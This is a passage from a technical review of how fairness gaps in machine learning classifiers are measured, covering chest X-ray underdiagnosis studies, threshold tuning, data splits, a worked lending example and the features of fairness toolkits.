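Groups with high underdiagnosis rates had fewer false positives, in which the model calls a healthy patient sick. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argued that the model must be selectively underdiagnosing these groups, because a model that was simply less accurate for them would make more errors of both kinds. A shift in these groups' scores would produce the same pattern.

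Their confidence intervals come from five training runs tested on the same patients, so they omit the uncertainty from the choice of test patients. That uncertainty is too small to explain the main result. In MIMIC-CXR, underdiagnosis rates differed by 12.2 points between groups defined by both race and sex. Lotfinia and colleagues calculated that chance would produce a gap of about 3.6 points, after allowing for repeated images.

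Researchers disagree about what causes the gaps. According to Lotfinia and colleagues, Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) argued that differences between groups in disease prevalence and label quality complicate the study of underdiagnosis. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) added that a random split gives the test set the same imbalances as the training set. In their MIMIC-CXR sample, 38% of Black patients' images had no finding, compared with 29% of white patients' images, and Black patients were younger on average.

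Such differences could shift the scores if a model can infer race, or something related to it, from the image. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) froze networks trained to detect disease and retrained only the last layer to predict age, sex or race. The networks' features contained considerable information about all three. But Glocker and colleagues point out that a network can contain such information without using it to detect disease.

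#### Resampling the test set

Glocker and colleagues wanted to separate the model's behaviour from the makeup of the test set. They kept the model fixed and resampled the test images with replacement, creating new test sets that corrected for differences in race, age and disease prevalence.

A simple example shows how this can change a gap. Suppose a model wrongly flags 10% of healthy patients under 60 and 30% of older ones, whatever their race. If 60% of the healthy white patients and 40% of the healthy Black patients are over 60, then

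- false positive rate, white patients = 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 10% = 22%
- false positive rate, Black patients = 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 10% = 18%

Giving both groups the same mix of ages removes the 4-point gap. Balancing only the share of sick patients would not remove it, because each rate is calculated among either sick or healthy patients alone. Balancing that share could matter if researchers also chose a new threshold on the new test set.

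In Glocker and colleagues' study, the racial gaps before resampling were 3 to 8 points in false positive rate and 5 to 7 points in true positive rate, while AUROC differed by at most 0.02. Resampling removed part of the error-rate gaps. Lotfinia and colleagues' results also suggest that patient mix explains only part of the gaps. When they compared racial groups within the same hospital, age band and X-ray view, the false positive rate gap was still significant in 88 of 117 models.

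Resampling adds no new patients, so estimates for small groups remain uncertain. The resampled gap indicates whether a model treats similar patients alike, while the original gap describes the errors each group would experience at that hospital. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues maintain that unequal underdiagnosis harms patients even if differences in prevalence explain it. They also warn that the labels, which software extracts from radiology reports, may repeat doctors' underdiagnosis. If a doctor missed a disease and the model misses it too, its miss counts as a correct answer.

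*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) reports the same inverse relationship between the two kinds of error in newer models tested on MIMIC-CXR. Underdiagnosis rates differed by around 20 points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40.

### Choosing models and comparing methods

In *MEDFAIR*, Zong, Yang and Hospedales (2022) compared ten bias-reduction methods with ordinary training on ten medical imaging datasets. They gave every method 20 tuning runs for each combination of dataset and protected attribute, and trained over 7,000 models in all. They split the chest radiographs by patient.

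They also reviewed how 17 earlier papers had chosen their final models. Five did not explain their rule, and one benchmark reported the best test result for each metric, which is test-set tuning. Zong and colleagues compared three rules for choosing among versions of an ordinary model:

- Overall performance: pick the version with the best validation result for all patients together.
- Minimax Pareto: consider only versions where no other version does better for one group without doing worse for another, and pick the one with the highest AUROC for its worst-off group.
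- Distance to optimal: note the best AUROC that any version reached for each group, and pick the version that comes closest to all of these at once.

They ranked the rules on each of 18 combinations of dataset and attribute and averaged the ranks. A Friedman test checks whether the average ranks differ more than expected by chance, and a Nemenyi test then identifies which pairs differ. With three rules and 18 combinations, two average ranks must be at least 0.78 apart to count as different.

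For the worst-off group's AUROC, the Pareto rule had an average rank of 1.49, significantly better than the overall rule's 2.53. For AUROC across all patients, the overall rule ranked better, at 1.56 to the Pareto rule's 2.29, but the difference of 0.73 falls just short of significance. The finding that the Pareto rule does not significantly reduce overall AUROC is therefore borderline. On average, the Pareto rule raised the worst-off group's AUROC by about 1.1 points on a scale of 100 and lowered the overall AUROC by about 0.5.

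Most of the large changes came from small datasets. The worst-off group gained 8.0 points on a dataset of 308 lung scans and lost 6.8 points on a dataset of 384 eye scans. On the two large chest radiograph datasets, the worst-off group gained between 0.1 and 0.6 points.

Zong and colleagues found that no method for reducing bias was significantly better than ordinary training, either on the original datasets or on data from another source. SWAD, which averages a network's weights over many training steps and doesn't use group labels, ranked highest for both overall and worst-group AUROC. With 11 methods, however, average ranks must differ by about 3.6 places to be significant, so the test could easily miss a modest improvement. These comparisons also used AUROC, so they would not detect a method that only brought the groups' error rates closer together at a shared threshold.

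Later benchmarks support the result. *FairMedFM* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2024) evaluated 20 large pretrained models on 17 medical imaging datasets and found that existing methods for reducing bias had limited effect. Tan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in their comparison of image methods, described earlier. *FairMedFM* also found that different models tended to show the same disparities on the same dataset. These disparities may come from the data, but models tested on the same patients also share the same sampling error.

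### Where recent studies fit thresholds and how they balance groups

Recent studies still differ on both points.

| Study | Split | Threshold | Data used to set it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues | Random, by patient | One for all groups, with the highest F1 score | Not stated |
| Lotfinia and colleagues | By patient where identifiers exist | One for all groups, with a true positive rate of 80% | Validation |
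| *FairREAD* | 10% for testing, five-fold cross-validation on the rest; grouping by patient not stated | One per group | Training |
| *False Confidence* | 70/10/20 by patient, stratified by sex, age and race | Fixed score for an acceptable outline | None needed |

In *FairREAD*, Gao, Hao and Zhou (2024) trained a network on CheXpert to remove demographic information from its features, then added that information back in a controlled way. They divided patients into eight groups by sex, race and age. For each group, they chose the threshold that made the true positive and true negative rates as equal as possible on the training data. As the earlier experiments showed, such thresholds may not work for new patients if the model has memorized its training data. Gao and colleagues could have used the validation data they had in every fold instead. They used the same procedure for every method they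 compared, but this still puts methods that memorize more at a disadvantage.

The study also tested several threshold rules on the same trained models. Averaged over four diseases, the equalized odds gap was 12.9 points with the study's own rule, 15.5 and 17.6 with two other standard rules, and 37.7 with a threshold of 0.5. Ordinary training with the study's rule gave a gap of 16.8 points, so changing the threshold rule could make as much difference as changing the training method.

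Gao and colleagues removed training images to make disease rates differ more between groups, so that their method would have more unfairness to correct. By contrast, *False Confidence*, the audit of neck vertebrae models, split its data by patient and then randomly dropped 112 of the women's scans so that each set had equal numbers of women and men. In training, this rules out unequal numbers as a cause of a gap between the sexes. In the test set it has little benefit, because each group's average doesn't depend on the size of the other group, and dropping scans makes the women's average slightly less precise.

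### Test images that a model has already seen

Splitting data by patient can't guarantee unseen test images if the researchers start from an encoder that someone else trained. RAD-DINO, one of the encoders in Lotfinia and colleagues' study, was trained on unlabelled chest radiographs. Its developers' published list of training images includes 114,625 of the study's 125,992 chest radiograph test images, including every CheXpert test image. A second encoder was trained on data from the same sources, with the diagnoses included.

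Lotfinia and colleagues repeated their tests without these two encoders, which left 91 chest radiograph models. AUROC still did not differ significantly between races, and the average false positive rate gap within hospitals was significant in 89 models. The randomly weighted encoder, which had not been trained on any images, showed the same pattern. The overlap therefore does not explain their main result, though it could make the affected models look more accurate than they would be at a new hospital.

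Test labels can cause a similar problem. *False Confidence* scored the same predicted outlines twice, once against expert-checked outlines and once against outlines from a second model trained on some of the same expert labels. The average overlap score was 0.897 with the expert-checked outlines and 0.973 with the machine-made ones. None of the 63 tests for group differences was significant with the expert-checked outlines, but 11 were with the machine-made ones, all for age. The age gap was smaller with the machine-made outlines, but it became significant because the two models made similar errors, which reduced the variation within each age group.

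## A protocol that makes fairness results comparable

Fairness results from different papers are comparable only if the researchers use the same population and formula and tune their methods in equivalent ways. The steps below are in the order a benchmark should follow.

1. Write down the population, the label, the groups and the formula for the metric before training anything. Regrouping people can change a model's gap several times over, and papers use different formulas under the same name.
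2. Split the data by person, so that nobody's records are in two parts, and stratify by label-group cell, so that no part has an empty or lopsided cell if the dataset has enough people to prevent it.
3. Publish the row numbers in each part and the number of people in each cell. Others can then test on the same people and calculate the sampling error.
4. Compute feature scales, replacements for missing values and all other data preparation from the training data only, because the test set should tell the model nothing.
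5. Give every method the same number of tuning runs, including the ordinary classifier, which the audit by Schelter and colleagues found at its default settings.
6. Choose settings and thresholds on the validation data by a rule stated beforehand, so that nobody can pick the rule that gives the best result.
7. Score the chosen model on the test set once. A test set that guides a second attempt has become a validation set.
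8. Repeat steps 2 to 7 with several splits and training seeds, because a single split is a single draw of the smallest cell.
9. Report the counts behind each group's rates and an interval for the gap.
10. Report every method's accuracy at the same permitted gaps, as Cruz and Hardt did, because a method that leaves a larger gap can more easily stay accurate.

Steps 7 and 8 seem to conflict. When researchers draw a new split, some people from the old test set move into the new training set, and the researchers may already have seen results for them. This does no harm if they fix the methods, settings and selection rule before the first split, run all the splits as one batch, and look at the test results only once the batch is complete. It does harm if they adjust a method after seeing the first split's results.

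The choice of datasets belongs in step 1, since an author who tries ten datasets can report only the three on which a new method does best. FairGround offers ready-made collections. Simson and colleagues built each one by starting with the pair of dataset and protected attribute on which fairness methods' results correlated least with their results on other pairs, then repeatedly adding the pair least correlated with those already chosen. The smallest collection contains five pairs, including tasks on heart disease, mortgage applications and police stops. Using a fixed collection prevents selective reporting, but this selection method may favor small datasets, because their results are noisier and noise does not correlate with anything.

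### An example with 5,000 people

Suppose a lender has one record for each of 5,000 past applicants, and researchers want to measure the equal opportunity difference between groups A and B. They split each cell 60/20/20.

| Cell | Training | Validation | Test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, repaid | 840 | 280 | 280 | 1,400 |
| A, did not repay | 1,260 | 420 | 420 | 2,100 |
| B, repaid | 180 | 60 | 60 | 300 |
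| B, did not repay | 720 | 240 | 240 | 1,200 |
| All | 3,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |

Their rule is to try 50 random settings per method, consider every pair of group thresholds, and keep the most accurate combination whose gap on the validation data is at most 2 percentage points. For one method, this gives thresholds of 0.50 for group A and 0.38 for group B. The middle column of the next table shows the result they should publish. The last column shows the result if they keep the same model and group A's threshold but choose group B's threshold on the test data.

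| | Tuned and scored on validation data | Tuned on validation, scored on test data | Tuned and scored on test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for B | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| True positive rate, A | 224/280 = 80.0% | 221/280 = 78.9% | 221/280 = 78.9% |
| True positive rate, B | 47/60 = 78.3% | 42/60 = 70.0% | 47/60 = 78.3% |
| Equal opportunity difference | 1.7 points | 8.9 points | 0.6 points |
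| False positive rate, A | 59/420 = 14.0% | 63/420 = 15.0% | 63/420 = 15.0% |
| False positive rate, B | 38/240 = 15.8% | 41/240 = 17.1% | 52/240 = 21.7% |
| Accuracy | 83.4% | 81.9% | 81.3% |

The standard error of the correctly measured gap is

√( 0.789 × 0.211/280 + 0.70 × 0.30/60 ) ≈ 0.064,

so the 95% interval is 8.9 ± 12.5 points, or from −3.6 to 21.5, where a negative value means that group B has the higher rate. The test set cannot show whether this classifier treats the groups equally. It does rule out a gap of 30 points.

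With test-set tuning, the researchers would report a gap of 0.6 points and lose only 0.6 points of accuracy. Five people in group B account for all of the improvement. Their classifier may be no worse for new applicants than the correctly tuned one, because both thresholds for group B are based on 60 people who repaid. Thresholds fitted to samples of this size leave a true gap of about 5 points on average, whichever set the samples come from. However, 8.9 is a valid but noisy estimate of the true gap, and 0.6 is not an estimate of it at all.

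Suppose the researchers repeat the procedure with 20 splits, and the gap, counted as A minus B, averages 3.0 points with a standard deviation of 8.4. They should keep the minus signs when they average, because without them even a procedure with no gap on average would appear to have one of about 7 points. They also cannot divide 8.4 by √20 to get the standard error of the average, because all 20 splits reuse the same 300 repayers from group B. A sample with 300 repayers from B and 1,400 from A has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so the interval should be no narrower than about −2 to 8. This average describes the training and tuning procedure, whose thresholds differ from split to split, so a lender who wants to know about one finished model needs the interval for that model.

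### Cells with very few people

The cell counts often show, before any training, that a group is too small for a useful result. The test from *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, for example, cannot detect a disadvantage in a group below a minimum size.

Merging small groups reduces noise and protects privacy, but the merged figure may hide opposite errors in the original groups. Anyone who merges after seeing the results can also choose the merger with the smallest gap. If researchers merge groups at all, they should decide before training and base the decision on something about the people, such as similar treatment in the past.

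Another approach multiplies each group's gap by its share of the population. A 50-point gap for a group that makes up 1% of people then counts the same as a 1-point gap for a group that makes up half of them. This keeps small groups with noisy estimates from dominating the result, but critics object that it may fail to protect those groups even when they face severe unfairness.

Pooling results across cross-validation folds tests every member of the cell once. For a cell of five people, that means five test cases instead of the one in a 20% test set. Pooling is worth doing when the whole dataset has a few dozen people in the cell, but five are too few for a reliable estimate even with pooling.

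The remaining option is to report that the gap cannot be measured. The smallest groups may then never get any protection, because no benchmark would ever show a problem, but a false number does not protect them either. The best compromise is to set a minimum cell size in advance, calculate the headline gap only for groups that meet it, and report raw counts and an interval for all the others. Later researchers can add counts such as "3 of 4 accepted" to counts from other samples. Adding counts from two papers on the same dataset would not help, since both may have tested the same four people.

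### Proportions in the dataset and in use

A stratified split gives the test set the proportions of the dataset, which may differ from those where people will use the classifier. In the example, 20% of group B repaid. If 40% of future applicants from group B will repay, the expected selection rates with the correctly tuned thresholds change as follows:

- group A: (221 + 63)/700 = 40.6%
- group B in the dataset: 0.2 × 70.0% + 0.8 × 17.1% = 27.7%
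- group B in use: 0.4 × 70.0% + 0.6 × 17.1% = 38.3%

The demographic parity difference falls from 12.9 points to 2.3, although no applicant gets a different decision.

It is better to keep the stratified split, publish the rates for each cell and let users reweight them, as above, than to match the test set to one expected population. Different users expect different populations, and discarding people to reach the right proportions wastes data. Reweighting assumes that the people in each cell resemble those the classifier will be used on. If repayers in a new region have different incomes or credit histories, their scores will differ too, and only data from that region can show by how much. Group thresholds have the same weakness. The Alan Turing Institute's *Threshold Optimiser* page warns that they may need recalibration when the input data shift.

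Reweighting also lets researchers depart from the dataset's proportions on purpose. If they put 120 of group B's repayers in the test set instead of 60, the standard error of that group's true positive rate falls from 5.9 points to 4.2, but only 120 repayers remain for training instead of 180. This tradeoff is reasonable for an audit, which aims to measure a gap, but poor for comparing training methods.

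### Datasets too small for a validation set

Suppose a dataset has 500 people, with 200 positives in group A and 40 in group B. A 60/20/20 split leaves eight of group B's positives for choosing thresholds and another eight for testing. Nested cross-validation uses more of them for both purposes:

1. Divide everyone into five outer folds, stratified by label-group cell, and set one fold aside for testing.
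2. Divide the other four folds into five inner folds. Train each setting on four inner folds and score the fifth, in turn, until everyone outside the test fold has a score from a model that did not train on them.
3. Use these scores to choose the setting and the thresholds.
4. Retrain with the chosen setting on everyone outside the test fold, apply the thresholds and record the decisions for the test fold.
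5. Repeat with each of the other outer folds as the test fold, then add up the counts from all five.

Each choice of thresholds now rests on 32 of group B's positives, and all 40 contribute to the final result.

Researchers should add up each group's counts across folds before calculating the gap between groups. Suppose both groups have a true positive rate of 0.8, and each of five folds has 40 positives from group A and eight from group B. The absolute gap within a fold then averages about 12 percentage points by chance, and the mean of the five gaps is still about 12. The gap calculated from the pooled counts averages about 5.5 points.

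The procedure has drawbacks. With 50 settings, it takes 5 × (50 × 5 + 1) = 1,255 training runs per method, compared with 50 for a fixed validation set. It also produces five models with five sets of thresholds, so the result describes the procedure rather than a single model that someone could inspect or deploy. The thresholds in step 3 come from models trained on slightly less data than the retrained model in step 4, so the retrained model's scores may be distributed a little differently. Since the five models share most of their training data, an interval that treats all the decisions as independent is only approximate.

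When the smallest cell has a few hundred people, a fixed validation set is simpler and good enough. When it has a few dozen, nested cross-validation is clearly better. Ordinary cross-validation still tunes on the test set, because the same folds both select the settings and supply the reported result.

Some software carries out part of the inner loop. The threshold tuner in scikit-learn uses five-fold cross-validation by default, and AutoGluon, a package that automates model training, can tune thresholds on predictions for people each model wasn't trained on. Both choose a single threshold for everyone. Scikit-learn stratifies its folds by label alone, so researchers who want balanced cells have to supply their own folds.

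### Missing group labels

An organization may have group labels in its historical data but not know a person's group when it makes a decision. Delaney and colleagues handle this case in OxonFair by training a second classifier to predict each person's group. The toolkit sets one threshold per predicted group, but it checks the fairness limit on the true groups in the validation data. A benchmark can include such methods if it compares them with others that also lack the true group at decision time, because a method that uses the true group has an advantage that no data split can remove.

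Dropping people who have no group label changes the population, and those people may be the ones with the worst results. Schelter and colleagues describe an imagined retailer whose classifier is less accurate for women who did not state their age. Removing those customers from the data would hide the lower accuracy. Fairlearn's guide to postprocessing drops three hospital patients of unknown gender from an example, with a comment in the code that this would be a red flag in a real application. Three people hardly matter among roughly 100,000, but when more labels are missing, those people should be kept as a "not stated" group with its own counts.

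If there are no group labels, researchers can collect them for the validation and test sets only. In the lending example, that means asking 2,000 people instead of 5,000. Some people will object to giving an organization sensitive information so that it can check for discrimination, and those who refuse may differ from those who answer. The alternative is to leave the gap unreported, since guessing people's groups is not enough to establish how the real groups fare.

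### Official splits and repeated random ones

Some datasets, such as CelebA, come with an official split. Everybody who uses it tests on the same people, so two methods can be compared person by person. Suppose two methods each have a true positive rate of about 0.8 on group B's 60 positives. If they were tested on separate samples of 60, the difference between their rates would have a standard error of 7.3 points. If they were tested on the same 60 people and disagreed on only six of them, the standard error would be about 4.1 points (√6/60). An official split also prevents researchers from trying random splits until one gives a good result.

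But a fixed split has only one sample of each small cell. If that sample is unusual, every paper that uses the split will have the same error, and the agreement between papers will make the error look like a real finding. Reusing the split for years also risks overfitting to its test set, because authors tend to publish the methods that did well on it.

Repeated random splits show how much the result depends on who is in the test set, but if each team draws its own splits, their results can't be compared person by person. A benchmark can solve this by publishing 20 random splits as lists of row numbers, and every team can use all of them. If a dataset has an official split, authors should also report the result on that split so that readers can compare it with older papers.

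### What existing tools enforce

FairPrep, the framework by Schelter and colleagues, comes closest to enforcing steps 4 to 7. User code can work with the training data but never has direct access to the test set. A run has three phases:

1. The framework trains the candidate models and computes their metrics on the validation data. It fits scaling and the replacement of missing values on the training data only.
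2. A function written by the user picks the best model from these metrics. Researchers can publish this function as their selection rule.
3. The framework applies the chosen model to the test set and returns the final metrics.

It also passes one random seed to every component. However, the design does not stop a user from reading the test metrics, changing the selection function and running everything again. The user is also responsible for step 2 of the protocol.

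FairGround standardizes the data instead. The quick-start example in its *FairML Datasets* documentation loads a dataset, prepares it and then splits it into three parts in a few lines of code. The default preparation replaces missing numbers with the median, so doing it before the split breaks step 4, although the effect on a median is probably tiny in a large dataset. The splitting function returns the parts in the order training, test, validation, so a user who expects the validation set second will tune on the test set without noticing. The overview does not specify whether the splits are stratified.

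ABCFair, by Defrance and colleagues, computes the same metrics for every method, for several ways of forming the groups, and on training, validation and test data. This removes most differences in formulas between users of the benchmark. Because its evaluator produces both validation and test results, users must decide for themselves which ones to base their choices on. The evaluator converts scores to decisions at a fixed threshold of 0.5. To tune thresholds, users can choose the benchmark's only postprocessing method, Cruz and Hardt's error-parity package, which sets a separate threshold for each group.

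*Engineering Fair Machine Learning Pipelines*, a workshop paper from IBM, proposes including protected attributes when stratifying and introduces code for this in the Lale library. Lale's functions stratify splits by label and protected attributes, create repeated cross-validation folds in the same way, and count the people in each cell. They reduce each attribute to two groups, a reference group and a monitored one, so they don't balance smaller groups within either. The splitting function makes only two parts, so users have to call it twice to get a validation set.

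Lale's description does not mention keeping several records of one person together. A splitter from RationAI keeps them together while trying to preserve class proportions. To balance label-group cells with it, researchers can pass the combined label and demographic group as the class. In such software, "group" usually means the records that must stay together, such as one patient's scans, not a demographic group.

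Tools for setting thresholds differ mainly in which data they use.

| Tool | Data used to set thresholds | Thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| OxonFair | Validation data that the user supplies | One per group, any number of groups, but slow with many |
| Fairlearn | Any data the user supplies; by default, it also trains the model on them | Per group, with some randomization |
| error-parity | Any data the user supplies | Per group, with some randomization |
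| AIF360 | Cross-validation, according to Delaney and colleagues | Per group, for two groups only |
| scikit-learn | Cross-validation by default, or separate data for a trained model | One for everyone |

Fairlearn's threshold tool can use validation data, although Delaney and colleagues wrote in 2024 that Fairlearn does not support it. With the option `prefit=True`, the tool accepts a trained model, and the user can then fit the thresholds on validation data. This isn't the default, and the examples in Fairlearn's guide fit thresholds on the training data even with that option. The same examples stratify the split by both label and group, so a reader who copies them will follow step 2 but not step 6. Fitting thresholds on the training data may be harmless with the logistic regression in these examples, but it could cause serious problems with a random forest.

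OxonFair requires validation data from the start, but it also evaluates on those data unless users name another dataset. In the lending example, this default would report the gap of 1.7 points, and users would have to supply the test set to get the gap of 8.9.

The tools also differ in their support for matched strictness. The error-parity package allows any equalized odds gap. Fairlearn's threshold tool used to force the gap to zero on the data it was given. Fairlearn's *v0.13.0* release notes list an option to allow a gap, except for equalized odds, and piwheels' *fairlearn* page dates that release to October 2025. A draft of the *v0.14.0* notes lists no further change to this tool. Researchers who compare methods on equalized odds therefore still need error-parity or OxonFair to allow thresholds the same gap as other methods.

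For step 9, Fairlearn's *v0.10.0* release notes list bootstrapping for the component that computes each group's metrics, so users can get intervals without writing their own code. Very small groups still need the Bayesian interval described earlier.

No tool in this list covers all ten steps. A workable combination uses Lale or Fairlearn's one-line method to split the data, OxonFair or error-parity to set the thresholds on validation data, and a published script to run every split before printing any test result.

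### When two published numbers may be compared

A reader can compare the gaps in two papers if the answer to each of these questions is yes.

1. Did both papers use the same version of the dataset, the same label and the same rules for dropping people? The number of records is a quick check.
2. Did they form the groups in the same way and use the same formula? If not, published counts for each label-group cell may allow the reader to recalculate the gap.
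3. Did they choose all settings and thresholds without the test data? If a paper describes only a training set and a test set, tunes something and mentions no cross-validation, the safe assumption is that it tuned on the test set.
4. Did they keep each person's records in one part of the data?
5. Do the methods produce the same kind of output, with the same knowledge of people's groups at the time of the decision?
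6. Did the methods have similar tuning budgets, and do the papers give accuracy at similar gaps?
7. Is the difference larger than its error? For separate test sets, the standard error of the difference is √(SE₁² + SE₂²). If both papers had test cells like those in the lending example, it would be about 9 points, and their gaps would have to differ by about 18 points before the reader could conclude that one classifier was fairer.
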